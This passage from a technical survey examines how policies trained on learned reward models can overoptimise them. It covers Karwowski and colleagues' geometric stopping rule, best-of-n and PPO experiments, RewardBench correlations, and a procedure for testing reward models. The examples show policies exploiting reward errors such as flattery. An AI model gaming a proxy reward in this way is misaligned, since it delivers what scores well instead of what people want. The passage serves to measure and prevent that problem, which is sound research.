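The distances also predicted which rewards would work after the researchers moved the wall. In the new maze, the reward learned from preferences gave a return of −5.0, compared with −6.6 for the true reward. No reward can really be better than the true one, so gaps of a point or two must come from the training algorithm. The AIRL rewards gave −22.7 and −29.0, which is far outside that range.

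### A geometric account

A reward's correlation with the true one depends on the data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the angle between two rewards in the space of policies. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, these descriptions fill a flat-sided shape, and a policy's return is the dot product of its description and the reward. The rewards (1, −1) and (1, 1) from the flattery example are 90 degrees apart if a policy can change both features freely, but their correlation of 0.98 on the data corresponds to an angle of 11 degrees.

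A two-dimensional example is enough to show how training against a learned reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The true weights are (1, −0.5) and the learned weights are (1, 0.5), which are 53 degrees apart. A policy's first feature total can range from −2 to 2 and its second from −6 to 6. Training starts at (0, 0) and follows *steepest ascent*, always moving in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. It first moves straight to (2, 1), where the learned reward is 2.5 and the true reward is 1.5. The first total can't go above 2, so training then increases only the second, ending at (2, 6). The learned reward doubles to 5, while the true reward drops to −1.

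If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the walls, the first stretch of the path always raises the true reward. Each wall the path hits changes its direction, and the new direction can lower the true reward. Along a path of steepest ascent, the learned reward also rises more and more slowly per unit of distance, so later stretches are riskier.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. Suppose the evaluator knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the learned one. If the path runs at an angle a to the learned reward, its angle to the true reward could be as large as a + θ. The true reward falls when that angle exceeds 90 degrees, so training should stop when cos a drops below sin θ. In the example, sin θ is 0.8, and cos a is 1 on the first stretch and 0.45 along the wall, so the rule stops training at the corner, where the true reward is highest.

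The rule is cautious and can give up reward by stopping early. If the learned reward had been exactly right, stopping at the corner would have earned 2.5 out of a possible 5. In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

The experiments covered small grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. Karwowski and colleagues drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and made the learned reward by blending in increasing amounts of the other. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage depends on how they made the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often a reward model trained on human preferences will fail. Neural network training only roughly follows steepest ascent, and developers rarely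 know θ.

### Language models on unfamiliar prompts

For language models, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the score from the reward model under test and a "gold" score, which stood in for true reward, as optimisation became stronger. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter model, which was also the starting point for every reward model under test. The prompts came from a different dataset than the one used to train those reward models. The gold score came from a larger reward model trained on the dataset that supplied the prompts.

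They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and best-of-n with n from 1 to 405. To express n as a distance from the starting policy, they used the KL divergence,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from a response's rank u, the share of the policy's responses that score below it. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the chosen responses gives the formula. The distance is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.0 for n = 405, and reaching 10 would take about 60,000 responses per prompt. Training can move further away without a larger pool, so best-of-n covers only the smaller distances.

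Two earlier methods for preventing overoptimisation each improved results under either PPO or best-of-n, but not both. GRM, which keeps training the reward model on text generation, raised the gold score under PPO, but its gold score fell as n grew in best-of-n. ODIN, which separates quality from length, improved modestly with best-of-n but got worse under PPO. Testing in only one setting would have missed one method's failure.

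Zhang and colleagues' method trains one network to predict both which response people chose and their scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. It had the highest gold scores in both settings. But the gold model is itself a learned reward model, so it could share errors with the models it is used to evaluate. A falling gold score is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a rising one is of real improvement.

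### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Training a policy is expensive, so developers would like to choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to the benchmark that Wu and colleagues transformed (section 6), has the largest comparison of benchmark scores with results from using the reward models. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score and the average best-of-16 result correlated at 0.87.

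The same study ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that benchmark scores only roughly predicted the quality of the resulting policies. Low-scoring reward models produced weak policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. The flattery example suggests that PPO and best-of-n differ partly because best-of-n only selects among responses the starting model already writes, while training changes what the model writes.

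The PPO scores are also optimistic in one respect, because the researchers reported the best intermediate policy checkpoint for each reward model. If a policy improved and then collapsed, its score comes from before the collapse. Developers can do the same only if they have an independent measure for choosing the checkpoint.

Even for best-of-n, benchmark scores don't always correlate strongly with results. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey earlier work in which rank correlations between pairwise benchmarks and best-of-n results ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. In their own experiment with six reward models that score individual steps of a mathematical solution, a model with moderate accuracy came first in four of six downstream tests.

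How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of policies trained against it depends heavily on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy predicted policy quality poorly, but a score that also measured whether the reasons were sound correlated with policy quality at 0.95 on one benchmark. A reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may be relying on a cue that the policy can learn to produce.

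There is less evidence for individual preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good responses that differ in whether they meet one user's stated requirements. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs and by the quality of the responses obtained by using each model for best-of-16 sampling or PPO. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks.

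Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts policy quality. A random ordering of six models would reach a rank correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. They point out that each model's accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, but this only makes each accuracy more precise, and the correlation is still computed from six models.

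Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy writes, training improves the true reward only slowly. For example, if a policy gives each of two answers half the time, the standard training signal is proportional to the gap between their scores. The signal is a hundred times weaker with scores of 0.51 and 0.50 than with scores of 1 and 0, although the ranking is the same. The spread of scores also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one starting policy may not be the best for another. Poor results after training can therefore mean that the policy barely changed, rather than that it overoptimised the reward model.

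### Running the test

To test a reward model under optimisation, the evaluator optimises a policy against it at several strengths and measures the true reward each time. Best-of-n is the cheapest place to begin. The evaluator generates N responses to each prompt once, perhaps 400, and gives each one both its learned score and its true reward. No new responses are needed for smaller n. If the responses are sorted by learned score from lowest to highest, the one in position i is the best of a random n with probability

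C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

because the other n − 1 must come from the i − 1 below it. Weighting the true rewards by these probabilities gives the expected result for every n up to N.

The evaluator next trains policies against the reward model, using several penalties and saving checkpoints. For models in the control tasks, the evaluator can instead increase the number of candidate actions. A model that ranks five candidates well may fail with a thousand, because a larger set is more likely to include an action that the model badly overrates.

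The true reward has to come from a source not used in the optimisation, such as a simulator, a constructed user's rules or fresh judgements from real people. If a second reward model replaces the people, it should have different training data and a different base model from the first. People should also check a sample of its judgements at the strongest optimisation setting, where its errors are likely to be largest.

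The evaluator repeats the test for each held-out direction. For a predictive model, the evaluator supplies a new w and optimises a policy for it. For a reward model for individual people, the evaluator fits the new person's weights, freezes them and optimises against the result. Barreto and colleagues did a mild version of this by selecting from up to 40 responses for constructed users.

Each direction needs its own curve, because averaging across directions can hide overoptimisation. Suppose the reward model assigns the weights (1, 1) to two new people, but one of them has the true weights (1, −1). The average of their true rewards is the correctness of the response, because their weights on flattery cancel. In the table at the start of this section, correctness keeps rising as the penalty weakens, from 0.94 to 3.00, so the averaged curve shows no overoptimisation, even though at the weakest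 penalty one person's true reward is 13 and the other's is −7.

For each direction, the evaluator should report the strength at which the true reward peaks, and the true reward both at that strength and at the strength the developer plans to use. If the true reward is still rising at the highest strength tested, the peak is unknown, and the report should give that highest strength. As with the worst direction in section 3, the evaluator should locate the peak on half of the prompts or starting states and measure its height on the other half.
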